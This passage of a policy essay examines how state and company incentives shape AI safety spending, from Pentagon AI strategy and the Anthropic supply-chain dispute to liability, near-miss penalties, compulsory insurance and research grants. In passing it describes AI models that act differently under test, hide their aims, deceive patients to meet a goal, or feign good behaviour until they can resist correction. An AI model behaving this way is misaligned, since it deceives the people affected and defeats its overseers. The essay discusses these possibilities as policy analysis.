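These cases show how warnings get lost, but not whether states or companies lose them more often. People choose such cases because they ended in disaster, and commissions rarely investigate when managers ignore a warning and no harm follows.

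### The US Navy's reactors

The strongest counterexample to the bureaucratic account is the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, usually called Naval Reactors. It is a state body with a military mission, and during the Cold War it was racing a rival power. Its first submarine, the *Nautilus*, went to sea in 1955, and the Navy reports more than 7,000 reactor-years of operation since then without a reactor accident.

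After the loss of a second space shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, the official investigators compared NASA with the Navy to see what NASA could learn. Their report and other accounts of the programme credit several features:

- One office is responsible for a reactor from its design to its disposal, so a designer can't leave a flaw for another ministry's operators to discover.
- The director serves for eight years. Hyman Rickover, the admiral who founded the programme, led it for more than three decades.
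- The engineers who set technical requirements don't answer to the people responsible for schedules.
- Crews have to report small problems, and managers ask for dissenting opinions even when everyone seems to agree.
- Inspectors from outside the ship examine each crew regularly and can stop it from operating the reactor if it fails.

Several of these address weaknesses described in the bureaucratic account. A director who serves for eight years is more likely than an official who leaves after three to still be in charge when a flaw causes harm. Unlike the designers at Chernobyl and the managers at NASA, Rickover also put himself at risk from a reactor failure by going on the first sea trials of almost every nuclear submarine the programme built.

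The Navy also had selfish reasons to care about safety. A submarine whose reactor fails at sea is useless in a war, and an accident would make foreign governments reluctant to let nuclear ships into their ports. Safety and capability were therefore closely linked, as they are in the parts of alignment research that make AI products more reliable.

State ownership can't explain the US Navy's good record, because other state reactor programmes did much worse. In January 1961 three men died at a US Army reactor in Idaho when one of them lifted a control rod too far. The design allowed a single rod to set off a runaway reaction. The Soviet navy, which had the same kind of mission as the US Navy, lost eight men to a coolant leak on the submarine K-19 in 1961 and ten to an explosion during refuelling in 1985. The three programmes had the same type of owner and similar technology, so their different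 records must come from something else, such as design, money or organisation.

It is also unclear how easily a government could create another programme like the Navy's. In the early 1950s, naval promotion boards twice passed over Rickover, the person most responsible for the programme's safety record. Under the ordinary career system he would have had to retire, and he stayed only because Congress intervened.

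The record isn't perfect. The submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people on board. Navy investigators thought a pipe had probably failed and let in water, and that the reactor then shut down, leaving the submarine without the power to surface. The reactor's automatic protection may have contributed to the loss, though this wasn't a reactor accident in the usual sense. In 2014 the Navy expelled at least 34 sailors for cheating on exams at a nuclear training site, where the cheating had gone undetected for years. Even a programme known for strict inspection can have the problem Fisman and Wang found in China.

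The statistics are also less conclusive than they look. Five large power reactors have melted down (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima) in about 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, or roughly one per 4,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the Navy would have had 1.75 meltdowns on average in its 7,000 reactor-years, with a 17% chance of none. Naval reactors are also smaller than commercial ones and usually run well below full power. The case for the Navy therefore rests on what investigators saw of its methods as well as on its clean record.

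### Limits of the comparison

All of these harms were limited. Chernobyl cost hundreds of billions of dollars and may eventually cause several thousand deaths from cancer, but most people in the affected countries survived. The survivors could investigate the accident, correct the first inquiry's mistakes and modify the other reactors. If an AI catastrophe killed everyone, no one would be left to learn from it, and even a much smaller one might leave no time to repair other systems built in the same way.

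Most of the better evidence also comes from events that happen often. Konisky and Teodoro could compare owners because thousands of facilities report violations every year. AI has few developers and a short history. Suppose five developers ran highly capable systems for ten years without a catastrophe. Those 50 developer-years would still be consistent with a risk of about 6% per developer per year, by the standard rule of thumb that the highest plausible rate after no events is three divided by the number of years. We therefore couldn't use a developer's clean record to tell whether its risk was 6% or negligible, whether it belonged to investors or to a state.

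The dangers in these cases were also fairly easy to see for anyone who looked. Engineers could take a used booster apart and measure the damage to its O-ring seals. Some AI models already distinguish tests from real use and could behave differently in each, so a good test result is weaker evidence than an undamaged seal. Rickover's engineers also had a working theory of reactor physics, which they could use to work out what might go wrong and how much margin to leave. Alignment researchers have no comparable theory of an AI system's aims.

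These differences weaken the encouraging evidence more than the discouraging evidence. The reactor owners Hausman studied learned about small failures quickly and lost money when they happened. The Navy could correct minor problems on one ship before they became serious on another. Neither safeguard works well against a danger that gives no small warnings. At Chernobyl, NASA and TEPCO, by contrast, people failed to act on written warnings, and there is little reason to expect fainter ones to work better.

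The comparison may also be too pessimistic because people who release a dangerous AI system, unlike NASA's managers, could die in the catastrophe themselves. Rickover's sea trials suggest that sharing the danger can help, at least when the person in charge believes it is real.

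## Examining governments' own AI programmes

Governments mostly buy advanced AI from companies instead of building it. The companies still decide how to train their models, but a government customer influences them through what it orders, how soon it wants delivery and which objections it will tolerate. Much of the public evidence comes from the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense since September 2025.

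### What the Pentagon measures

The Department of War (2026) set out its plans in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a six-page memorandum that Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on 9 January. It calls military AI a race and names seven "Pace-Setting Projects", which range from AI agents that help plan battles to chatbots for the department's three million staff. Officials work under these rules:

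- Project leaders demonstrate progress to senior officials every month, and users have to demonstrate a first version within six months.
- The department's AI office measures how quickly the projects put systems into use, and these figures are a focus of the monthly reports.
- The same office ranks a larger group of AI projects by speed and impact.
- New commercial models should be in use within 30 days of their public release.
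- A "Barrier Removal Board" meets every month and can waive any requirement that isn't in law.

The memorandum also requires the department to eliminate "blockers" to testing, certification, data sharing and contracting, which could mean faster tests or fewer tests. Lopez, in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, quotes a speech in which Hegseth said the speed figures would become "the new benchmarks" for programmes across the department. He called barriers to testing, data sharing and contracting "operational risks".

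Suppose a project leader has six months before the first demonstration and wants to spend two of them checking how an AI agent behaves when its orders conflict. She will have little to show in two of her six monthly reports, and if the check finds a fault, she will fall further behind. The strategy does not require projects to count faults found or accidents avoided. The only test of a model's behaviour it requires is a benchmark for "model objectivity", which is mostly about political bias.

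This is close to what Wolf's theory of internalities predicts. It makes sense to measure speed in an organisation that has been too slow, but officials who want promotion will then aim for speed even where it doesn't help the department's purpose.

Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* goes further but overstates the case by arguing that the department measures success by the rate of adoption, not by reliability. The strategy also calls for measures of how much each system helps a mission, and a chatbot that keeps getting things wrong won't help much. Releasing a system to users early can reveal ordinary faults within days, but it is a poor way to find a fault that appears once in a million uses or only when nobody is watching.

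### What "imperfect alignment" means

Hegseth also writes that the department has to accept that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This looks like an official admission that the state puts speed before alignment, but the strategy never defines "alignment", which could mean either of two things.

The word could have its usual meaning in AI research, that a system pursues the aims its developers intended. In that case, the department would be accepting the risk of using models that sometimes do things their commanders don't want. Many readers would take the word this way in a document about AI models.

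It could also mean agreement between people or offices. Elsewhere the strategy describes itself as "aligned with America's AI Action Plan" and orders that existing guidance "aligns with" its directives. The sentence before the disputed one is about how fast the department learns and adopts AI, so Hegseth may only have meant that offices should act before everyone agrees on the details.

The text doesn't make clear which he meant or estimate either risk, so the reporting rules are better evidence than the sentence. Whichever he meant, the rules put pressure on officials to move quickly.

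*Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, from INSS, a research institute at the US military's National Defense University, warns that competition with other states pushes American forces to adopt AI faster and can compromise careful deliberation. None of this pressure comes from profit.

The US Navy's AI strategy aims to "push risk determinations to the lowest level". Someone close to a system may understand its faults best, but may also have a deadline to meet. The Navy's reactor programme does nearly the opposite, since its engineers set technical requirements without answering to the people in charge of schedules.

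### The president's directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, is more balanced. It too demands faster adoption, but it requires AI systems for national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour to pursue given objectives, which is almost a definition of alignment. Agencies must prioritise research on it, and intelligence and defence officials had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI.

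In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, two former national security officials assess the memo. Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks it requires both speed and safeguards rather than trading one for the other. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity with the Biden administration's policy than the rhetoric suggests, but he doubts that people will trust this White House to carry it out.

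The directive doesn't specify an amount for the research, and Congress would have to provide the money. It also sets no monthly measure of progress on steerability. An official who can't satisfy both documents will probably follow the one her superiors check every month.

### The office that tests weapons

The Pentagon already has an independent office that looks for faults in new weapons. Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after rifles jammed in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun failed its tests. The office oversees the testing of new weapons under realistic conditions, and its director reports to both the secretary of defense and Congress.

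In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian staff to 30, end its contractor support and drop any work that the law didn't require. He argued that redundant functions were slowing the delivery of weapons. According to CBS News, the office cost about $377 million a year and the order was supposed to save more than $300 million. The saving is less than 0.05% of an annual defence budget of over $800 billion.

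The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the results a year later in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). These figures come from its tables:

| | Before the order | After the order | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian posts | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Weapons programmes to oversee | 265 | 173 | – |

Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives a higher starting figure of 126 posts, of which 106 were filled. Even on GAO's lower figure, the office went from about three programmes per post to almost six. The list of programmes is shorter partly because of the cuts and partly because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged some of them.

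Staff told GAO that they had taken on programmes in areas they didn't know well, and that this raised the risk of soldiers receiving weapons with unrecorded faults. They also lost access to test data for about two months when the contractor's work stopped. The military can avoid some tests by using a fast-track route for new weapons. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 fast-track programmes.

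DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives a more favourable account, describing the office's evaluations as timely, rigorous and independent. But by the end of July 2026, DOT&E's website no longer carried any of its unclassified annual reports, according to a letter from members of Congress, released by the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

This office tests weapons and doesn't do alignment research, and GAO didn't identify a weapon that failed because of the cuts. But the office had nearly everything one would want for an independent AI tester, including a legal mandate and the right to report directly to Congress, and the head of the department it checked could still remove most of its staff in one order.

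A public developer may cut safety work as readily as a company does, but its cuts can be harder to hide. Congress did find out about the Pentagon's cuts. Its auditors published staff numbers and interviews 13 months after the order, Congress passed a law requiring the Pentagon to request enough money for the office, and staffing is back to half its former level. When OpenAI gave its Superalignment team a fraction of the computing power it had promised, outsiders learned of it only because former staff talked to journalists.

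### Public caution

Some public bodies have no AI system of their own to deliver. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models that companies have built and runs the Alignment Project, which gives grants to outside researchers. Its budget is small compared with a developer's, but its staff lose nothing if a model is delayed. However, it mostly depends on companies to let it test their models before release, which gives it a reason not to embarrass them.

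Other bodies can stop a model, as the US Commerce Department did on 12 June 2026, when it used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. In June the president had also asked companies to let the government see their top models up to 30 days before release, under a voluntary scheme that was explicitly not a licensing requirement. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the Anthropic episode and argues that companies now need a licence in practice.

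The government took two leading products off the market for 19 days, which no competitor or customer could have done. This is strong evidence against the claim that states always hurry, but weaker evidence that the government is concerned about alignment, because export controls exist mainly to keep technology away from foreign rivals. The Information reported in November that the administration has refused to release information about its testing framework, so outsiders can't check whether the framework includes tests for hidden aims.

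Chinese officials have become more outspoken about the risk of losing control of AI. In November 2026, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that China's account of the talks between Presidents Trump and Xi that month called for keeping AI "always under human control". These statements make it easier for a Chinese official to argue for caution, but they do not commit anyone to a budget or a delay.

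Incentives vary more between these bodies than between governments. The last column of this table is partly a judgment based on each body's task, since few of them publish how they assess their staff.

| Body | Main task | What gets its officials into trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon project leaders | Putting AI into use | Being slow |
| Pentagon testing office | Finding faults in weapons | Missing a fault, or holding up a favoured programme |
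| Commerce Department's export controls | Keeping dangerous technology from rivals | Letting something through |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Testing models and funding research | Missing a danger, or losing companies' cooperation |

The bureaucratic account fits the first row well and only partly fits the others. But the project leaders had the secretary's support in 2025 and 2026, and the testing office lost two thirds of its posts within weeks.

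### The dispute with Anthropic

Buying AI from a company should in principle add a check, because the company can refuse an order that it considers unsafe. Anthropic tried this in 2026. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The company's terms for the military prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could not see what the military did with Claude or switch it off. In autumn 2025 the Department of War asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

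Part of Anthropic's reason was technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how serious a mistake could be. Alignment research should produce warnings of this kind. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called the company's concerns understandable but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He said that if Anthropic did not agree within three days, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

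Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed, under a law Congress wrote to stop adversaries from sabotaging military computers.

The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. A month later a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority thought the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case,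 which was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

The department has a reasonable argument. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and an army can't depend on a supplier that might withdraw a tool during a war. Anthropic accepted that the military makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. If the department had simply changed suppliers, the case would have little bearing on safety.

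The attempt to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor changes other companies' incentives. Anthropic's own agreement with the department was worth up to $200 million, but a company that sells AI to businesses could lose far more if all defence contractors had to drop it. The dispute didn't ruin Anthropic, but a smaller supplier might not have survived it. A supplier that studies how its models fail in combat will find more reasons to object, so it may prefer not to do that research.

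The president's June directive makes part of this policy permanent. It requires agencies to end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with it. In principle this covers a company that keeps selling unreliable systems as well as one that restricts how its systems are used. The directive also requires that no company be able to disable or materially change a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects soldiers from a supplier suddenly withdrawing or altering a system, but a developer who discovers a dangerous flaw in a model already in use would need an official's permission to fix it.

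### When the state protects its contractor

A contractor can escape the legal cost of an accident in ways that an ordinary company can't. In 1988 the US Supreme Court heard the case of a Marine helicopter pilot who had drowned because an escape hatch opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. It ruled in *Boyle v. United Technologies* that a military supplier isn't liable for a faulty design if three conditions hold:

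1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment matched them.
3. The supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government didn't.

The third condition stops a company from hiding what it knows, but gives it no reason to look for more. Nobody knows how courts would apply the rule to an AI model, since no one can write a precise specification for everything a model might do.

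In the earlier example, a $2 billion measure that halved a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster was worth $400 million to the owners of an $800 billion company. If the law protects them from lawsuits and an accident would cost them only $20 billion in lost contracts, the measure is worth $10 million to them, which leaves almost no profit motive for safety.

The government could order the safety measure and pay for it, and the contractor would gladly do the work at a profit. Safety therefore depends on the official who writes the order. If she has to report progress every month and expects to change jobs before any harm appears, she has little reason to ask for the measure. The contractor ignores the harm too, because it won't have to pay for it. A state contractor can therefore combine the failures of the market and the bureaucracy. Staff do move on quickly. DefenseScoop reports that many senior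 leaders and technical employees have left the Pentagon's AI office since Trump's second term began.

A contractor that refuses unsafe work can also correct an official's mistake, as Thiokol's engineers tried to do before the Challenger launch. Whether that happens depends on how much the contractor would lose by refusing. Anthropic lost a customer when it held out, and Thiokol's managers gave in to avoid such a loss.

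### Chinese developers

China's leading models also come mostly from companies, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, but the state has more ways to direct them. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register before they offer many kinds of generative AI to the public. A 2024 technical standard requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse. Much of the assessment concerns forbidden content. A company can pass by training its model to give acceptable answers, and officials learn little from that about how the model would behave with more power and less supervision.

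State direction can slow AI development. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's, and that technical problems then delayed the model. The officials wanted independence from American suppliers, but the delay unintentionally gave safety researchers a little more time.

A Chinese developer may worry less than an American one about lawsuits from foreign victims, who would find it hard to collect damages, but it has more to fear from its own government. In November 2020 regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, a Chinese payments company, two days before trading was due to start. The state's protection is therefore conditional, and a company will work hardest to avoid whatever officials punish. If *Qiushi*'s warnings about AI escaping human constraints become part of the assessments,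 Chinese companies could gain a stronger reason to fund alignment research than lawsuits give American ones, but the warnings will change little if the assessments stay focused on content.

### Forecasts of a single American project

Some forecasters expect the US government to do more than buy AI systems. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that by 2027 or 2028 the government would have some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence. He expected the AI laboratories to work for the government much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin work for the Pentagon. Later that year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project.

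*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario from the AI Futures Project, shows how a merger might help with alignment. In the more hopeful of its two endings, the president uses the Defense Production Act to move most of the trailing companies' computing power to the leading one. The leader can then slow down and work on alignment without losing its lead. In February 2026 Hegseth threatened to use the same law to make Anthropic remove its restrictions.

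Current policy doesn't point towards a merger. In its strategy, the Pentagon prefers competition to central planning, and the June directive calls for several suppliers, with building AI inside the government as a fallback. Nguyen describes the United States as a customer for a technology it "cannot replicate". Policy could change quickly after a serious accident or a Chinese breakthrough, but the government already directs companies through contracts and export controls without owning them.

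### What merging the laboratories would do

The fullest analysis of such a merger is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. It discusses domestic racing separately from racing with China.

A single project would have no Western competitors to race. Forethought expects this benefit to be smaller than it looks, because teams inside the project might still compete and regulation could slow separate companies too. A merger would also end some useful competition, since rival companies have a reason to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

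Forethought's list leaves out an important gain from a merger, the reduction in free riding. None of the five laboratories in the earlier example would pay for the $300 million safety project alone, but a merged project would have reason to fund it because it would receive the whole $500 million benefit. Its managers would still have to prefer the research to further work on capabilities.

Merging the laboratories could lengthen or shorten the United States' lead over China. Combining their computing power might lengthen it, and a country with a long lead has time to pause when its systems become dangerous. But China might merge its own laboratories in response, or try harder to steal the American model. Bureaucracy might also slow the merged project. And if politicians had justified the project as the way to beat China, they would find it hard to stop it when a pause was most useful.

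The racing model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which the chance of disaster is one minus the lead divided by enmity, shows what has to happen for a merger to help. These numbers are invented:

| Case | Lead | Enmity | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a merger | 0.2 | 0.8 | 75% |
| The lead doubles and China doesn't react | 0.4 | 0.8 | 50% |
| The lead grows by half and enmity rises | 0.3 | 1.0 | 70% |
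| China keeps pace and enmity rises | 0.2 | 1.0 | 80% |

A merger lowers the risk only if it increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases enmity. Forethought suspects that China would speed up enough to intensify the race, but calls the overall effect very unclear. The model also leaves out the race between Western companies, which a merger would reduce.

Forethought's best guess is that merging would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate so much power in one place. Forethought worries that this could lead to a coup or a permanent dictatorship, and doubts that a project with such powerful AI would keep obeying rules meant to restrain it.

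Competition between companies weakened Anthropic's position in its dispute with the Pentagon, which could disregard the company's objection because it had other suppliers. But because Anthropic was a separate company with other customers, it could refuse, argue its case in public and sue. An engineer who raised the same objection inside a single national project could resign, but the project would keep the model.

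## Matching the remedy to the failure

A law that makes companies pay for disasters gives them no reason to share their research, and a grant for shared research doesn't make a careless company more careful. Neither changes how a ministry promotes its staff. This section therefore lists each remedy under the failure it is meant to correct.

### Making companies pay for harm

The $800 billion company in the earlier example valued a $2 billion safety measure at only $400 million, because even in a $5 trillion disaster it could not lose more than it owned. Its owners would buy the measure only if they stood to lose at least $4 trillion (0.0005 × $4 trillion = $2 billion). A court can't fix this by awarding higher damages after the disaster, because the company would have no money left to pay them.

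American law may not even put the whole $800 billion at risk. A victim usually has to prove negligence by pointing to a reasonable precaution the developer failed to take. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill that would replace this with strict liability, under which a developer pays however careful it was. The bill would apply once a frontier model had caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption to critical infrastructure. It would also cancel contracts that pass the cost on to customers.

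Strict liability would make the company more likely to lose its $800 billion after a disaster, but it wouldn't raise that limit. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ketan Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability can give worse incentives than negligence near this limit. Under strict liability, a precaution that shrinks a $5 trillion accident to $1 trillion is worth nothing to the owners, who lose everything either way. In a negligence case, the same precaution might convince a jury that the company had been careful. If it raised the company's chance of escaping liability by 50 percentage points, it would be worth $400 million to the owners (0.001 × 0.5 × $800 billion). Even a precaution that guaranteed a win in court would be worth only $800 million.

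Liability of either kind can also make a company less willing to look for dangers, since plaintiffs may use whatever it finds against it. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that failed to investigate, and personal liability for directors who hired no independent evaluators before a catastrophe, but he doubts that this would be enough. He also warns that a company facing a ruinous judgment has little left to lose, so it may race faster, hoping to earn enough to survive.

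### Charging for near misses

Nobody can collect damages for the worst disasters, so in *Your AI Breaks It?* the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts charge developers for the risk earlier, when a smaller accident reveals it. In his example, an AI system recruiting patients for a drug trial can't find enough of them honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some suffer terrible side effects. The patients' injuries are limited, but they show that the system will deceive people to reach its goal. Weil would have the developer pay for the injuries, plus punitive damages for the larger catastrophe it had risked.

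Suppose there are 100 near misses like this for every $5 trillion disaster. If the company has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the disaster, it should expect 0.1 near misses over the same period. It could pay $800 billion after a disaster, which leaves $4.2 trillion that nobody could collect. Dividing that by 100 gives a penalty of $42 billion for each near miss. The company would expect to pay $4.2 billion in penalties, on top of the $0.8 billion it already expected to lose from a disaster. The total is $5 billion, the same as society's expected loss. A measure that halved both the near misses and the disasters would now be worth $2.5 billion to the company, so it would pay the $2 billion.

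The method works only if there are enough near misses. Weil explains that if there were 1,000 for every catastrophe, courts could charge for harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, while ten would probably be too few to deter the most extreme risks. If courts could take everything the $800 billion company owned each time, they would need six near misses for every $5 trillion disaster. For human extinction they would need about 4,250, counting only American lives at $10 million each. There might be no near misses if a misaligned system behaved well until it was strong enough to resist correction.

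A company might also prevent near misses without reducing the danger. Suppose a $100 million filter would halve the near misses without affecting the risk of disaster. It would save the company $2.1 billion in expected penalties, making it a much better buy than the real safety measure. Commenters raised this problem under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his proposal. Weil agreed that this was a risk and replied that the penalty should depend heavily on whether the precautions that prevent the small harm would also prevent the large one.

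A court would have to estimate both that connection and the number of near misses per disaster. If it guessed 1,000 near misses when the truth was 100, it would set the penalty at $4.2 billion instead of $42 billion. The safety measure would then be worth only $610 million to the company, so the company wouldn't buy it.

The proposal also needs new law. American courts award punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on a disaster that didn't happen. He thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make the change, and they could announce it before the first accident. The Constitution may also be an obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If the patients in the drug trial received $10 million in compensation, a $42 billion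 penalty would be 4,200 times that amount.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can make safety worse, because an insured company no longer pays for all of its own accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent claims outweigh this effect. An insurer can inspect its clients, charge careless ones more, require certain safeguards as a condition of coverage, or pay for safety research.

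Trout expects insurers to make the most effort when they have a few large clients, each with a policy big enough to hurt the insurer. It also helps if the insurer specialises in one industry, has no competitors that could copy its research, and is a mutual, meaning that its clients own it. American Nuclear Insurers fits most of this description. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects power stations regularly and sets premiums partly by what the inspectors find. Studies of pollution insurance show a similar pattern. Cover for catastrophic leaks seems to reduce accidents, while cover for small, frequent pollution sometimes increases them.

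Insurers do much worse when the harm appears decades later, as it did with asbestos, or when criminals cause it deliberately. They also fail badly when they haven't thought of the danger. Trout gives the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the long COVID lockdowns as examples, and adds that governments didn't foresee them either.

The insurance available is small next to a $5 trillion disaster. Trout puts the limit of private cover for one company at about $20 billion. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) gives a similar figure, the low tens of billions, and describes anything much larger as nearly uninsurable. If the company in the example bought $20 billion of cover, it and its insurers would together stand to lose $820 billion. The $2 billion measure would then be worth $410 million to them, instead of $400 million.

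Trout accepts that insurance does little to change the limit on how much a large company can lose. He doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave very differently if they had to keep $20 billion in cash to cover accidents. In his view, insurance would help mainly by correcting other problems, such as overconfident founders, pressure for quick growth and neglect of shared research. Premiums make a company pay this year for a distant risk.

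He proposes a requirement with these features:

- It covers only the few developers at the frontier, and only named catastrophic risks.
- Each developer needs at least about $2 billion of cover.
- The policy can't leave out attacks on infrastructure, biological weapons or the other large risks that insurers usually exclude.
- The insurer has a strong credit rating, and a developer can't use an insurance company that it owns by itself.

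The ban on self-owned insurers matters because the largest technology companies already have them. Ordinary insurers probably wouldn't offer policies much above $500 million, so Trout wants the government to encourage developers to form a mutual insurer. If they refused, the government would threaten to make the insurance industry provide the cover jointly, at a higher price. At a premium of 10%, $2 billion of cover would cost each developer $200 million a year.

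A mutual would also make it harder to avoid paying for shared research, because every developer would have to join and would gain if research reduced claims. Similarly, the nuclear industry's mutual insures only members of an industry institute that inspects plants and conducts research. But Trout doesn't expect an insurer to pay for speculative new ways of building AI that have no bearing on its clients' existing products.

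An insurer that owes at most $2 billion has no financial reason to consider losses above that amount, so it disregards even more of the potential harm than the company does. Halving a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying out $2 billion saves the insurer $1 million on average, which doesn't justify demanding a measure that costs $2 billion. Insurance is more likely to get companies to adopt cheap precautions they had overlooked. Trout expects measures against insurable disasters to reduce the risk of extinction too. That seems plausible for better security, but less so for detecting a model that hides its aims.

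Sceptics also doubt that anyone can price the risk. Trout replies that insurers could start with crude measures, such as how widely a company deploys its models, and could demand specific safeguards before they know the right premium. Cyber insurers, for example, already require clients to use more than a password to log in. Another worry is that insurers would help clients avoid lawsuits instead of accidents. Trout thinks this is the worst way for insurance to fail, and he recommends strict liability partly because it leaves less to dispute in court.

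Trout also considers the danger that private inspectors would replace public ones. He answers that insurers sometimes develop a safety standard and then lobby the government to require it, as they did with car airbags. His nuclear example is weaker support than it looks, because a federal regulator can also close an unsafe plant, so insurers may not deserve all the credit. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though it did not fund his research.

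### Safety rules before release

A rule that takes effect before any harm occurs can work even if the company couldn't pay for a disaster. Suppose the law bans releasing a model without the $2 billion measure. The measure is already worth $400 million to the company, so a penalty of just over $1.6 billion would make it comply. If inspectors caught only one violation in ten, the penalty would have to exceed $16 billion, which an $800 billion company could still pay. The rule also applies to the company's rivals, so complying doesn't put the company at a disadvantage.

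Regulation is difficult because the regulator has to know what to require. Weil doubts that anyone can write rules that would make frontier AI safe, short of a ban on models above a certain level of ability. Developers understand their own systems better than officials do, so he would rather charge them for the risk and let them choose the precautions. His *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) replies to three scholars who saw lawsuits as a stopgap until proper regulation arrived. Ramakrishnan, one of the three, still thinks regulation is necessary. He wants the law to make developers investigate their risks and to let officials or independent experts check that they have.

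A company that must pay for its risks will use its knowledge to reduce them, but it may also prefer not to learn about new ones. A legal duty to run certain tests and show an outsider the results would keep companies from avoiding that knowledge. It would also give courts better evidence for setting penalties. California's SB 53 already requires the largest developers to disclose their safety protocols, and New York's RAISE Act will do the same when it takes effect in January 2027.

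In Tsoy's model of a supplier and several product firms, minimum safety standards raise investment, but very strict ones reduce profits and could slow the adoption of AI or drive the supplier out of the market. That would be a serious drawback for the everyday errors he models. But if an AI system had a 1% chance of killing everyone, a rule that kept it off the market would be working as intended.

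### Paying for shared research

Even a company that paid for all the harm it caused would have too little reason to do research that mostly helps others. Weil acknowledges this and suggests prizes and government subsidies.

**Grants.** In an earlier example, any of five laboratories could spend $25 million on an attempt with a 20% chance of producing a method worth $100 million to each of them. No laboratory would try, because the attempt was worth only $20 million to the one that paid for it. A $5 million grant would make up the difference. The attempt is worth $100 million on average to the five laboratories together, so they would gain $80 million after paying the remaining $20 million, for $5 million of public money.

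The official who awards the grant has to pick the laboratory and the project. She may favour work that looks new or will produce a paper before her next review. She also can't tell whether the laboratory would have paid for the project without the grant. Grants to universities and nonprofits carry less of this risk, because these institutions rarely have a product to spend the freed money on.

**Prizes.** A $25 million prize would also persuade a laboratory to make the attempt, since it would then have a 20% chance of gaining $125 million. On average the prize would cost the funder $5 million, the same as the grant. The funder chooses only the goal, and researchers choose how to reach it. However, a university team that couldn't profit from the method would need a prize of $125 million. It would also have to raise $25 million in advance, with an 80% chance of winning nothing.

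A prize also needs a judge who can recognise success, which is easy for a faster version of a known test but much harder for a method meant to remove a model's hidden aims. A model that had instead learned to hide those aims better would look just as good.

**Joint funding.** A compulsory levy on all five laboratories would stop each from waiting for the others to pay. For the earlier $300 million project, each would contribute $60 million and gain $100 million. But if the laboratories chose the projects, they would still reject the $600 million project that was worth $500 million to them and $10 billion to the public, unless the public contributed a little over $100 million. The fund's board should therefore include people who don't work for the laboratories, or it will keep choosing what the laboratories want.

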